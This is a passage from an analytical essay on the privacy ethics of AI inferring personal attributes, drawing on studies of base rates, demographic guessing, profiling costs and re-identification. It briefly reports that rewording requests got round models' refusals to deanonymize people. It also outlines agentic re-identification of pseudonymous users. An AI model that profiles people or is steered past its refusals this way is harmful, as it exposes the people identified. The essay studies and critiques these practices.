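Each question about each person counts as one case. The leakage rate is the share of all cases in which the public record states or implies the answer. Reading accuracy is the share of those cases that the reader gets right. Lucky guessing is the share of all cases that the reader gets right without support from the record.

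Suppose a hundred people post in the forum about commutes, and three readers try to work out where they live. Twenty people have given away their city, as the commenter with the hook turn did, and the other eighty have given no clue to where they live. Six of the twenty and twenty-four of the eighty live in the same large city, thirty people in all.

| Reader | Right about the 20 who gave it away | Right about the other 80 | Accuracy |
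|---|---|---|---|
| Reads fairly well, and otherwise names the largest city | 15 | 24 | 39% |
| Reads perfectly, and otherwise stays silent | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Reads nothing, and always names the largest city | 6 | 24 | 30% |

The first reader scores 0.39, which is the leakage rate (0.20) times reading accuracy (0.75), plus lucky guessing (0.24). The second reader never makes a mistake but has the lowest score, ten points below the third reader, who hasn't opened any posts. The third reader also appears to have a reading accuracy of 30 percent because he is right about six of the twenty people. For this reason, Al Ameen wants researchers to exclude answers based on base rates when they measure reading.

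He applied this to sixteen invented firms, with 128 questions about each, such as whether it was about to be taken over. Six readers, four of them language models, went through the firms' public documents. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a correct answer about any firm. Someone who always gave the most common answer would have been right in 479 of the 1,842 cases he could mark, or 26 percent, and this accounted for most of every reader's score. Guessing mattered even more when the subjects were sixteen invented people instead of firms.

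Invented firms may leak less than real ones, though. Facts about a real firm are connected in many ways that nobody planned, so a hiring freeze might show up in how quickly the firm answers its customers. A fact about an invented firm leaves only the traces that the author or generating program put there. Al Ameen doesn't claim to know the leakage rate even for invented firms, because somebody would have to judge, case by case, whether the documents support the answer.

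The formula also helps to interpret the Reddit result. Staab and colleagues kept only attributes that they could infer, so the record supported nearly every case on their test. The leakage rate was therefore close to 1 by construction, and the 85.5 percent roughly measures reading accuracy. It does not show that GPT-4 could infer 85.5 percent of such attributes for Reddit users in general. If the researchers found every attribute that the record supported, the leakage rate across all 4,160 possible labels was about 28 percent, in forums chosen because people talk about themselves there. GPT-4 may have found support that the researchers overlooked.

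In practice, how much a record leaks depends partly on who is expected to read it. A comment about a hook turn gives no clue to the writer's location if the reader has never heard of the manoeuvre, but a model that knows a little about every city's roads can draw supported inferences from many such innocuous remarks. Al Ameen instead treats the leakage rate as a property of the record alone. This suits the objection that humans infer attributes too, because a comment would then give away the same things to a stranger and a model, who would differ only in how well they read it.

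### When 79 percent means nothing

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how models choose posts for a social media feed. In a supplementary test, three models were asked to infer an author's attributes from the text of a single post. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey, so the ground truth didn't depend on a reader's judgment.

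Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, got the author's race right 79 percent of the time. Always answering "White" would have produced the same score, because 79 percent of the authors were White. Claude was right about the race of 96 percent of the White authors, 17 percent of the Black authors and 22 percent of the Hispanic authors. It was almost never right about Asian or mixed-race authors.

On two of the nine attributes, Claude did modestly better than always guessing the most common answer. It was right about gender 69 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for that baseline, and about political ideology 35 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent. On six others, including age and income, it did no better than the baseline or did worse.

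Claude's answers still carried some information about race, although too little to raise the overall score. It called 17 percent of the Black authors Black, but at most 4 percent of the White authors, since it identified 96 percent of them correctly. Comparing accuracy with the base rate can show that a high score means little, but it can also hide a weak signal like this one.

The posts were also very short, averaging 92 characters, whereas GPT-4 had about eleven comments per person in the Reddit study. A human reader would struggle with one tweet too. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to answer for at least 76 percent of the posts, so Pagan and colleagues could conclude little about these models. But when Staab and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, no company's models refused more than about 11 percent of such requests.

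All three models in that test were older than the leading systems of 2026. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tests some newer models on three short answers that community college students wrote by hand about what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 17-year-old boy wrote, in careful and rather formal sentences, that happiness has many interpretations and that he was unsure if he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within. A 45-year-old man wrote that he would need season tickets to the ice hockey to be happy. Lee chose these answers because they don't fit stereotypes of the people who wrote them.

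In July 2026 she gave six models the three answers, along with the three ages and genders, and asked them to match each answer to an age and gender. Random matching gets one in three right on average.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Errors on the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
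| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

*Results when the models received no information about where the answers came from.*

The three weakest models did no better than chance and were more confident than Claude Fable 5, which was nearly always right. They mostly attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, and in some cases it went with fewer. Lee then told the models the correct answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 described its choice as stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. It could describe the mistake but evidently still made it in other sessions.

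When Lee took away the list of ages and asked for a free estimate, every model did badly on the boy. She accepted any estimate within three years of 17, or a range that included it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct a third of the time and Claude Fable 5 about a quarter, while the three weakest models never were. Claude Fable 5's 94 percent had therefore depended on a kind of elimination. It could identify the 17-year-old when it knew that one of three writers was 17, but it usually couldn't tell that the writer was 17 from the text alone.

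Some models became more accurate when Lee reminded them that people adapt their writing to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. But Claude Fable 5 became less accurate when she mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. Most students at such colleges are adults, so this true information may have made it less likely to give the right answer.

These figures should not be read as error rates for the models. Matching the same three texts correctly in 33 of 36 sessions repeats one good judgement, and doesn't show how often a model would be right about other people. Lee calls the work a case study of a mechanism, and human readers show it too. The Twitter players and Flekova's crowdworkers also assumed that a style of writing belonged to a kind of person. Because no human readers judged these three answers, it is impossible to say whether people would have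 done better than DeepSeek V4, but it would be unsurprising if many of them had also attributed the boy's answer to an adult.

### "Everything from everything"

Results like these cast doubt on a belief that has become common in discussions of privacy, that AI can infer any fact about a person from any other. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this belief "everything from everything". Many privacy laws give extra protection to certain categories of data, such as health records or religious beliefs. If a company can deduce someone's health from her electricity bill, these categories begin to look pointless. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call abandoning the categories for this reason "privacy nihilism".

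They reply that many of the most startling results come from a bad habit they call "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated idea to fit data that has little to do with it because the data was easy to get. In one well-known project, researchers paid people online to complete a questionnaire about depression, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and trained a program to predict the result from the colours in their Instagram photographs. The program learned to link colours with questionnaire scores, which is not the same as detecting depression. A doctor making that diagnosis would combine such a questionnaire with interviews, a medical history and examinations.

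Engelmann and Nissenbaum find that developers choose what is convenient at each stage of building a program that infers personal attributes. They collect whatever data is easy to get. When they need ground truth, they often hire people to label the data. These workers may disagree about a label such as race, and the developers usually settle it by majority vote, which leaves no record of the disagreement in the data. Sometimes developers base one inference on another. One project used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was walking, then used the walk to infer the owner's emotions, so any error in the first step carried over into the second.

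The last stage is evaluating the results. Developers report an accuracy score, but nobody can say how high is high enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention a program that uses an American's face to predict, with 72 percent accuracy, whether they are a Democrat or a Republican, and ask whether we should say that it works. A program's output is also usually a probability, which its designers turn into a classification by choosing a threshold. If the program gives someone an 80 percent chance of being a Democrat, it classifies her as one when the threshold is 79 percent but not when it is 81 percent. People do something similar when they stop considering that they might be wrong, like the visitor who took Jones for a janitor, but designers choose a specific number and can be asked why they chose it.

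Their criticism also applies to some of the studies of language models. Staab and colleagues created their ground truth for income by reading comments and judging what the commenters probably earned. GPT-4o counts the user who finds libraries boring as disagreeable, which is a clear case of conceptual overfitting. But the criticism has much less force when the attribute is a matter of fact and the evidence bears on it. Living in Melbourne isn't a contested concept, for example, and waiting for hook turns is good evidence of it. The same goes for a writer's first language, which affects her English in ways that language teachers can explain.

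The argument is also limited because a bank or an advertiser may not care whether an inference makes conceptual sense, as long as it predicts something profitable. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves observe that American insurers use credit scores to set premiums, on the theory that people who handle money well also drive carefully. Someone could still lose a job because of a correlation that doesn't explain what depression is. Their argument shows that we shouldn't credit AI with unlimited insight, but it does less to reassure people whom others judge by AI's output.

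Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference is a serious problem for any law based only on the type of data, and they propose that regulators also consider who receives the information and on what terms. Their criticism also bears on premise 3, because if many machine inferences are as weak as they think, machines are more like people in this respect than either admirers or critics of AI suppose. A program that infers depression from the colours of photographs resembles a listener who infers a college education from seven words, since both rely on a flimsy association that sometimes happens to be right.

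### Cues that people don't notice

A model might match people's accuracy by using cues that people can't detect, as the LessWrong commenter suspected after trying the GPT-4 base model. "The same material" in premise 3 would then be true only in the sense that a human reader would have the same material, even though she couldn't use those cues.

The Reddit study offers some evidence that GPT-4 relies on the same cues as people, because it generally did worse on the labels that the researchers had found harder. The exception was that it did better on the fourth grade of difficulty than on the third. Staab and colleagues explain that the fourth grade often required looking something up, such as where people drink a particular local drink, while the third required more reasoning. GPT-4 had an advantage on the fourth grade because it knew more, and a person with a search engine could have matched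 it. But the study was unlikely to reveal cues that people can't detect, because it tested only attributes that a person had detected.

Programs that identify a writer's native language often rely on small habits, such as how often the writer uses "the" or which prepositions she prefers. Readers can see each instance, and an experienced teacher will recognise many of these habits. But no reader counts every article and preposition over several hundred words and compares the counts with those for ten other groups of learners. We can't tell from a language model's answers whether it does anything like this. It doesn't need to detect anything hidden to succeed, and may just be adding up many details that a person would see and ignore.

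Models don't reliably report what they are using either. Al Ameen asked four language models to support their answers about the invented firms with quotations from the documents. Depending on the model, between 49 and 73 percent of the answers supported by quotations were correct. He points out that a model produces the quotation alongside its answer, so the answer may not have come from the quotation. Pagan and colleagues note that a model's answer to a question about an author may also differ from what it has picked up and uses when it ranks her posts. A model could therefore fail a test like theirs and still treat Black and White authors differently.

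An experiment could settle much of this by giving human readers and a model the same texts, whose authors had described themselves. The readers would have plenty of time and a search engine. If their accuracy stayed at the base rate while the model's rose well above it, and they still couldn't see the connection after learning the answer, the model would be using cues that people don't perceive. The native-language studies come closest, but they tested people and language models on different essays.

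The answer would matter for Hanin's test for carelessness as well as for premise 3. The test depends on what someone should have been aware of, and nobody could reasonably expect a commenter to guard against what her prepositions reveal when neither she nor anyone she knows could have noticed it.

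## What changes when inference is cheap and fast

A model can affect the people it reads about without noticing anything a human reader would miss. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, write that models threaten pseudonymous users more by cutting the cost of identifying them than by exceeding human ability. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. If so, premise 3 still holds, and the dispute is over whether the same operation on the same material deserves the same verdict once it costs a hundredth as much (premise 4).

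### Where "100 times cheaper" comes from

The hundredfold figure comes from Staab and colleagues, who also reported that GPT-4 was 240 times faster than people. Two researchers, each working about eight hours a day, took a week to label the 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in under half an hour.

| | Researchers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all 520 profiles | 112 hours | 27.5 minutes |
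| Cost for all 520 profiles | about $2,250 | about $20 |
| Cost per profile | about $4.30 | about 4 cents |

*The researchers' cost assumes a wage of $20 an hour.*

Much of the speed-up comes from processing several profiles at once. The script sent GPT-4 eight profiles at a time. Had it sent them one by one, the job would have taken up to 220 minutes, and GPT-4 would have been about 30 times faster than the researchers instead of 240. OpenAI's rate limit was the bottleneck. Staab and colleagues point out that without it the whole set would take about 20 seconds, the longest GPT-4 spent on any single profile. The speed-up would then be about 20,000-fold.

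People can work in parallel too, and 240 of them would have finished the labelling in 28 minutes for the same total wage. But somebody would have had to find them, explain the task and trust them with the results, whereas the user of a model only has to change a number in a script.

The researchers' hours also included work that a profiler would skip, because they had to rate each conclusion for their answer key. Their hours average about 13 minutes per profile, but a few long profiles took more than half an hour each, and Staab and colleagues say that a profile of average length took only a few minutes. At four minutes, a profile would cost $1.33 in wages, about 35 times as much as GPT-4. At four minutes and $5 an hour, it would cost 33 cents, about nine times as much. On the other hand, OpenAI announced a threefold price cut for newer versions of GPT-4 soon after the study first appeared.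 "A hundred times cheaper" is therefore a reasonable guess for one task at one wage, but the true ratio could easily be several times smaller or larger.

The $20 covers only the use of GPT-4. Someone still has to collect the comments and write the script. But with a language model, no one has to gather labelled examples and train a separate program for each attribute, a requirement that held back earlier profiling software. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 some American census records with one attribute missing. Without special training, it guessed place of birth, income and gender almost as well as programs trained on about 100,000 such records.

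### Prices since then

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, measured the time and cost of a more ambitious task. Their software, AutoProfiler, collects a user's posts and builds an open-ended profile, which may cover anything from her job to her health. Profiling a Twitter user with about 120 posts took 30 seconds and cost 59 cents at OpenAI's June 2024 prices for GPT-4. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need about an hour, including note-taking and web searches, at a cost of $30. By that estimate, AutoProfiler was about 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. The hour is a round figure based on their own labelling, and they did not time any professional investigators.

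AutoProfiler's 59 cents per profile is about fifteen times what Staab and colleagues paid the year before. The software reads more text and calls the model repeatedly to plan, extract and check, so each profile uses about 91,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 9,000 of output. A stripped-down version cost 23 cents per profile, but its profiles were less often good enough to identify the public figures in the test. Profiles can get more expensive even as models get cheaper to run, because people who can afford a more thorough profile may ask for one.

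The prices published in 2026 are for an even harder task, identifying people by name. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per attempt for a model that searched the web on its own, and they say it did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. They tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. Before the test, they removed the links and other direct identifiers. They also tried the model on 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews the AI company Anthropic had published.

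Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, used location data instead of writing. They simulated three weeks of phone signals around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers, then had a model work out who each volunteer was.

| Test | Cost per attempt | Correctly named | Cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | $1 to $4 | 226 of 338 | $1.50 to $6 |
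| Interviewed scientists (Lermen and colleagues) | $1 to $4 | 9 of 33 | $3.70 to $14.70 |
| Swiss volunteers (Thees and colleagues) | $2.24 | 18 of 43 | $5.35 |

*The last column divides the cost of all attempts by the number of correct names.*

About 90 percent of the names the model gave for Hacker News users were right. But these users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify. The scientists are a more realistic test, although the only way to confirm the nine matches was to compare each interview with the scientist's public record.

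Success also depends heavily on what people write about. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set their system so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method that used no language model. When the only clues were the films people had discussed on Reddit, it linked 2.8 percent of the accounts at the same level of reliability.

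Thees and colleagues' model took 17 minutes per volunteer, longer than the ETH researchers spent on an average Reddit profile. Thees and colleagues didn't time a human analyst, but they don't think speed on a single case is the main advantage. They put more weight on the low cost, the ability to run many cases at once, and not needing a person to do the work. The last of these matters for reasons besides wages. An employee asked by her manager to find out which staff are criticising the company under pseudonyms understands the request, and she can refuse or warn them. A model may refuse too, but Lermen reports in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that small changes to the wording were enough to get round the refusals his team met.

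Speed matters most when someone has to decide quickly. A landlord can't spend 13 minutes reading a caller's old forum comments while she waits on the line, but he could wait 20 seconds for a model to do it. A model would save him no time with her accent, which he hears within seconds.

### How a small fall in price can change who is at risk

The price of an inference could matter morally even if the inference itself stays the same. In a simple model, a firm profiles someone whenever it expects to gain more than the profile costs. If knowing where a forum user lives is worth 50 cents to the firm, it profiles nobody at $4.30 and everybody at 4 cents. The price could fall from $4.30 to 51 cents over several years without affecting any users, but a further fall of two cents would affect all of them.

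Profiles of some people are worth more to a firm than profiles of others. For example, a forum might have 100,000 users. Ten are rich enough that a profile of each is worth $1,000, while profiles of another 990 are worth $5 each and profiles of the remaining 99,000 are worth 50 cents each.

| Price of a profile | Users worth profiling |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 |
| $100 | 10 |
| $10 | 10 |
| $4.30 | 1,000 |
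| 60 cents | 1,000 |
| 40 cents | 100,000 |
| 4 cents | 100,000 |

The fall from $100 to $10 makes no difference to anyone, while the fall from 60 to 40 cents exposes 99,000 people. Jane, the commenter on Schneier's blog, was worried about these people. The jump is abrupt because I assumed that most users are worth exactly the same amount. If their values were spread evenly between nothing and $5, the number of users worth profiling would rise steadily as the price fell. For something like advertising, though, it seems plausible that most people are worth a similar, small amount.

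The firm's expected gain also depends on how often the inference is right. Suppose the firm gains 60 cents from a correct guess and loses 10 cents on a wrong one. An inferrer who is right 85 percent of the time is worth about 50 cents per person (0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 10 = 49.5). At $4.30 per person, even a perfect inferrer wouldn't be worth hiring. At 4 cents, the firm comes out ahead with any accuracy above 20 percent, so it could profit from a model that is wrong about three people in four. The calculation leaves out the harm a wrong guess does to the person it is about, unless a law or bad publicity makes that harm expensive for the firm.

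The same arithmetic suggests that people could protect themselves by making inference fail more often, because each success would then cost more. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), three models tried to identify the people in 53 transcripts that another language model had anonymised. None refused. In the anonymised version that the study highlights, two models identified two people each and the third identified seven. If each attempt had cost $2, a correct name would have cost about $53 for the first two models and $15 for the third. At either cost, a firm would lose money identifying a forum user worth $5 to it, but would still profit from identifying one worth $1,000. With so few transcripts, the true success rates could be considerably higher or lower.

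### Practical obscurity

Some facts are protected because finding them takes so much work that hardly anyone looks, even though nothing forbids it. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity".

The phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Most entries on a rap sheet are public somewhere, because courts and police stations keep their own records of arrests and convictions. The journalists argued that Medico therefore had little privacy to protect. The Court let the FBI withhold the record because it saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the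 country and a computerised summary in one place.

The Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, so it decided only what the government had to hand over. A reporter could still have visited every courthouse in person. A rap sheet also collects facts that somebody has written down, whereas nobody had recorded that the hook-turn commenter lives in Melbourne. But the decision contradicts Samaritans' assurance about Radar, because on the Court's reasoning people can lose privacy even when the data was already public.

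In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) explains how the effort an act requires can take the place of a rule against it. Laws, social norms, markets and physical barriers all discourage behaviour by attaching penalties, expense or effort to it. A landowner who wants to keep strangers out can rely on the law of trespass, a fence, or both. Other barriers were not designed and exist only because of the current state of technology. People expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because nobody can see into it from a distance, so legislators have never needed to forbid looking.

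Surden calls such barriers "latent structural constraints", and compares what they protect to legal rights. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld held that someone has a right of this kind when other people have a duty not to do something to her. If a barrier reliably deters them anyway, she gets much the same benefit without a law. But she loses it when a new technology lowers the barrier, and legislators may not realise that they were relying on the barrier until it has gone. Surden wanted them to look in advance for interests protected in this way and decide openly which ones deserve a law.

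Bankston and Soltani, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to turn this idea into a test that courts could apply to the police. Prompted by a Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a car, they compared the cost of different ways of tracking a suspect. According to The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014), they put the cost of secretly following one person at $250 an hour on foot and $275 by car. The police can also hide a radio beeper on the suspect's car, but officers still have to drive after the signal. GPS needs no pursuit, and they found that it costs about a tenth as much as a beeper, according to a blog post called *equilibrium adjustment and actual cost* (2014). In a summary of the essay that Schneier quoted in *The Changing Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani proposes that a new technique invades a reasonable expectation of privacy when it cuts the cost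 tenfold.

Both published comparisons of models with people would pass that threshold, since they found the models 50 and 100 times cheaper, though the second figure fell to nine when the worker was assumed to be faster and paid less. A fixed ratio is easy for a judge to apply, but it can miss the changes that matter most. On the imaginary forum, a tenfold fall from $100 to $10 affected nobody, while a fall of one third, from 60 to 40 cents, affected nearly everyone. A series of smaller improvements could also escape the test if courts compared each technique only with the one before it. For example, two successive techniques, each nine times cheaper than the one before, would together cut the cost 81-fold.

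European law takes cost into account less mechanically. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, information counts as anonymous if no one is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available. Thees and colleagues argue that data that used to be anonymous in practice may no longer be, now that identifying someone takes minutes and a few dollars. A dataset could therefore become personal data in law without any change to its contents.

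### A right to other people's inefficiency

A defender of the objection can accept all these figures and reply that nobody has a right to keep other people inefficient. When shoppers became able to compare prices online, expensive shops lost customers, but the shoppers did not wrong them. High costs also never protected people equally, because a rich employer could always hire a detective. They protected ordinary people mainly from others who were no richer, and they hindered journalists who had good reasons to investigate.

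The reply is correct that a long-standing obstacle doesn't become a right. But the objection also relies on premise 2, that people mostly do nothing wrong when they infer things about each other, and people came to accept that premise when most inferences took some effort. Suppose a village lets anyone fish in its lake when everyone uses a rod, and then a newcomer arrives with a trawler. The villagers have no right to make him fish badly, but he can't treat the lack of a quota as agreement to trawling, since they didn't need a quota when everyone used a rod. Similarly, people may have let strangers infer whatever they liked from forum posts because hardly any stranger would take the trouble.

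This answer rebuts one of the defender's arguments, but it doesn't prove that cheap inference is wrong. The villagers might discuss the trawler and decide they want the extra fish. Surden points out that costs are a crude kind of rule, because they prevent harmless and useful activities along with harmful ones. For example, no health department could pay people to check millions of tweets for signs of flu, a use that even Rumbold and Wilson would allow. Bringing back the old costs for every inference would therefore be a mistake.

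It is better to ask what rule people would have wanted if the cost hadn't made one unnecessary. They probably wouldn't have banned comparing prices, but they might well have banned looking into closed bags. Drawing inferences from forum posts is somewhere in between. Reddit forbids its users to post each other's private information, which suggests that users would care if someone worked out where they all live. But that rule covers publishing the information, and a firm could infer it without publishing anything.

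The effort of prying also used to be evidence of motive. Someone who spent an evening reading a stranger's old comments to find out where she lived showed an unusual interest in her, and most people would find that disturbing even if he did nothing further. The norm against prying works partly because prying takes time, so people rarely do it without a reason. A firm that profiles a forum for 4 cents per user has no particular interest in any of them. Users may find this less sinister than a stranger's curiosity, but they can no longer count on being uninteresting to protect them from being profiled.

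These effects come from the low cost of inference, whether a person or a model does it. If a firm found people willing to label profiles for about 19 cents an hour, and they worked as fast as the ETH researchers, it could match GPT-4's price and forum users would lose the same protection. They would have kept the protection of obscurity if GPT-4 had cost $4.30 per profile. The lower cost is therefore not evidence that model inference differs in kind from human inference, but it is a good reason to doubt that norms suited to expensive inference also suit cheap inference.

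The defender's reply is also weaker for old posts than for new ones. When Reddit users wrote the comments that Staab and colleagues later collected, they had little reason to expect that anyone could profile them for a few cents. They can delete the comments, but not the copies other people have made. People who post today have had more warning, so Hanin's test for carelessness would count more against them. They could leave out their city, job and hobbies, but as Lermen and colleagues observe, such details are a large part of what makes online communities worth joining.

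## What changes when one system infers about everyone

When a profile costs a few cents, a firm can profile more people or read more about each person. Writers on privacy often call both "scale", but they affect people differently. A model that reads one post by everybody in a country covers millions of people but has very little evidence about any of them. If it instead reads everything one man has posted since 2012, it may infer things that his friends have never noticed. Reading more about each person allows aggregation, combining many traces of one person into a conclusion that no single trace supports.

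### A good test applied to everybody

Suppose a model reads the posts of 10 million people to find the 1 percent who have a gambling problem. It correctly classifies 95 percent of the people who have the problem and 95 percent of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| No gambling problem | 495,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,900,000 |
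| Total | 590,000 | 9,410,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 16 percent of the people the model flags have a gambling problem. The model correctly flags 95 percent of people with a gambling problem and wrongly flags 5 percent of those without one, but the second group is so much larger that most of the flagged people come from it. Labeling everyone as not having a gambling problem would be right 99 percent of the time, which beats the model's overall accuracy, but it would identify no one who has one.

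The 16 percent doesn't come from scale. If a stranger applied an equally good test to one person picked at random, and the test flagged her, the chance that she gambled would also be 16 percent. But people rarely pick at random. A woman starts to wonder about her brother after he has asked to borrow money for the third time, and by then the chance is well above 1 percent. The same test serves her much better:

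| Share of those tested who have the problem | Share of those flagged who have it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A system that makes inferences about everyone has no specific reason to examine each person, which makes its results less reliable. For the same reason, requiring police to have grounds for suspicion before a search makes the results more reliable, as well as protecting people's privacy.

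A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful, because the people the model flags are sixteen times as likely as average to have the problem. A charity that sent them all a helpline number would do little harm to the 495,000 who don't have the problem, but a lender that turned them all down would do those people a great deal of harm.

### One mistake, made everywhere

People often misjudge each other, but someone misjudged by one lender can usually try another. Suppose ten lenders each want to avoid gamblers, and each mistakes 5 percent of the 9.9 million people who don't gamble for gamblers. If their mistakes are independent, about 4 million people are misjudged by at least one lender, but only about 630 are misjudged by five or more, and practically nobody by all ten.

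If all ten lenders use the same model on the same posts, they still make 4.95 million mistakes in total, but all of them fall on the same 495,000 people, who get the wrong verdict from every lender. The shared model spares about 3.5 million other people any mistake, which a defender could fairly count in its favour, but the people it misjudges have nowhere left to apply.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that the main moral problem with arbitrary decisions by algorithms is that many employers can reject an applicant for the same silly reason. Together they then shut him out of a large part of the job market without any justification. Creel and Hellman don't think that one employer wrongs him merely by rejecting him for a silly reason.

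Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call reliance on one shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and so can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they model two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own human reviewer or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second works from the same ranking as the first, so a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated gets no independent second assessment. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two together would have hired better people if both had kept their human reviewers. This can happen without any disaster or design flaw, but only if the algorithm's advantage is modest, since a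 sufficiently accurate algorithm would lead to better hires even when both firms used it.

Shared mistakes also mean that a second opinion from the same model adds little. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy checked the 590,000 flagged people, it would clear most of those who don't have a gambling problem, and about 78 percent of the people flagged by both tests would have one. Running the same model on the same posts again would leave that share near 16 percent.

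Human mistakes are also correlated. The players who guessed the age and gender of Twitter users mostly shared the same stereotypes, and a man who sounded Black in Woodside could not escape prejudice by calling the next landlord. Not every firm uses the same model, but different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. The three weakest models in Lee's small test mostly attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the same older woman. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Switching to a lender that uses another company's model may therefore help an applicant less than he expects.

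### Being known by someone you don't know

We can usually infer things about the people who infer things about us. The dinner guest noticed the missing ring, and his host may have noticed how much he drank. In a village of 200 people who all know each other's business, each villager knows about the same 199 people who know about her. Gossip there can be cruel, but anyone who spreads it can be gossiped about in return, which gives people a reason for restraint.

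A firm that profiles 10 million people differs from a person who guesses things about an acquaintance, because most of the people it profiles have never heard of it. They also can't make similar guesses about the firm, since it has no private life.

Many acceptable relationships are one-sided. A doctor learns a great deal about his patients and reveals little in return, but he owes them confidentiality. A firm that profiles forum users reveals nothing in return and owes them no confidentiality unless a law or contract requires it.

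In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin proposed that citizens be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. Schneier replied in a 2008 essay that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer and a driver show each other their identification, the officer gains far more power over the driver than the driver gains over the officer. Similarly, a full profile of the lender's chief executive would not help a borrower get a loan.

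An organisation can also make inferences about a whole population without a machine. By 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants watching a population of 16 million. Its officers inferred who was disloyal from visits, letters and stray remarks. A nosy neighbour might have done much the same, but hardly anyone would defend the Stasi on those grounds. Its coverage was far from the only thing wrong with it, since it also opened people's post and had them imprisoned. But the example shows that premise 2, that people's inferences are mostly permissible, does little to justify an organisation that watches a whole country, even one that employs only humans. The Stasi needed one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, whereas an organisation with a model needs hardly any staff.

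### How weak clues add up

Aggregation can raise problems even when the inferences concern only one person. Suppose people with a gambling problem are twice as likely as others to complain about money before payday. One such complaint raises the chance that a man has the problem from 1 percent to about 2 percent, which is too low to support a conclusion. But if he leaves several independent clues, each twice as common among people with the problem, every clue doubles the odds.

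| Number of clues | Chance of a gambling problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

Real clues are rarely independent. A man who is short of money may complain about both his rent and payday, and the second complaint adds little to the first. So the chance usually rises more slowly than in the table.

Friends also combine clues, but only the ones they happen to come across. Someone might mention his debts in one forum, his insomnia in another and the football results in a third, so that no single audience sees all three. This separation protects him, perhaps without his knowing, and a model that reads all three forums removes it.

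*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested aggregation on data that people hadn't written themselves. It used the advertisements that Facebook showed 891 Australian users between 2021 and 2023, saved by a browser plug-in the users had installed. The users had also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, which provided the ground truth. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first guessed each user's attributes from a single Facebook session, with about seven advertisements on average. It then guessed again from its notes on all the user's sessions, which covered nearly 500 advertisements per person.

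| Attribute | One session | Whole history | Always giving the sample's commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59% | 75% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 20% | 41% | 21% |
| Party preference (five options) | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 10% | 9% | 16% |

*Share of correct guesses. The last column follows from the make-up of the sample.*

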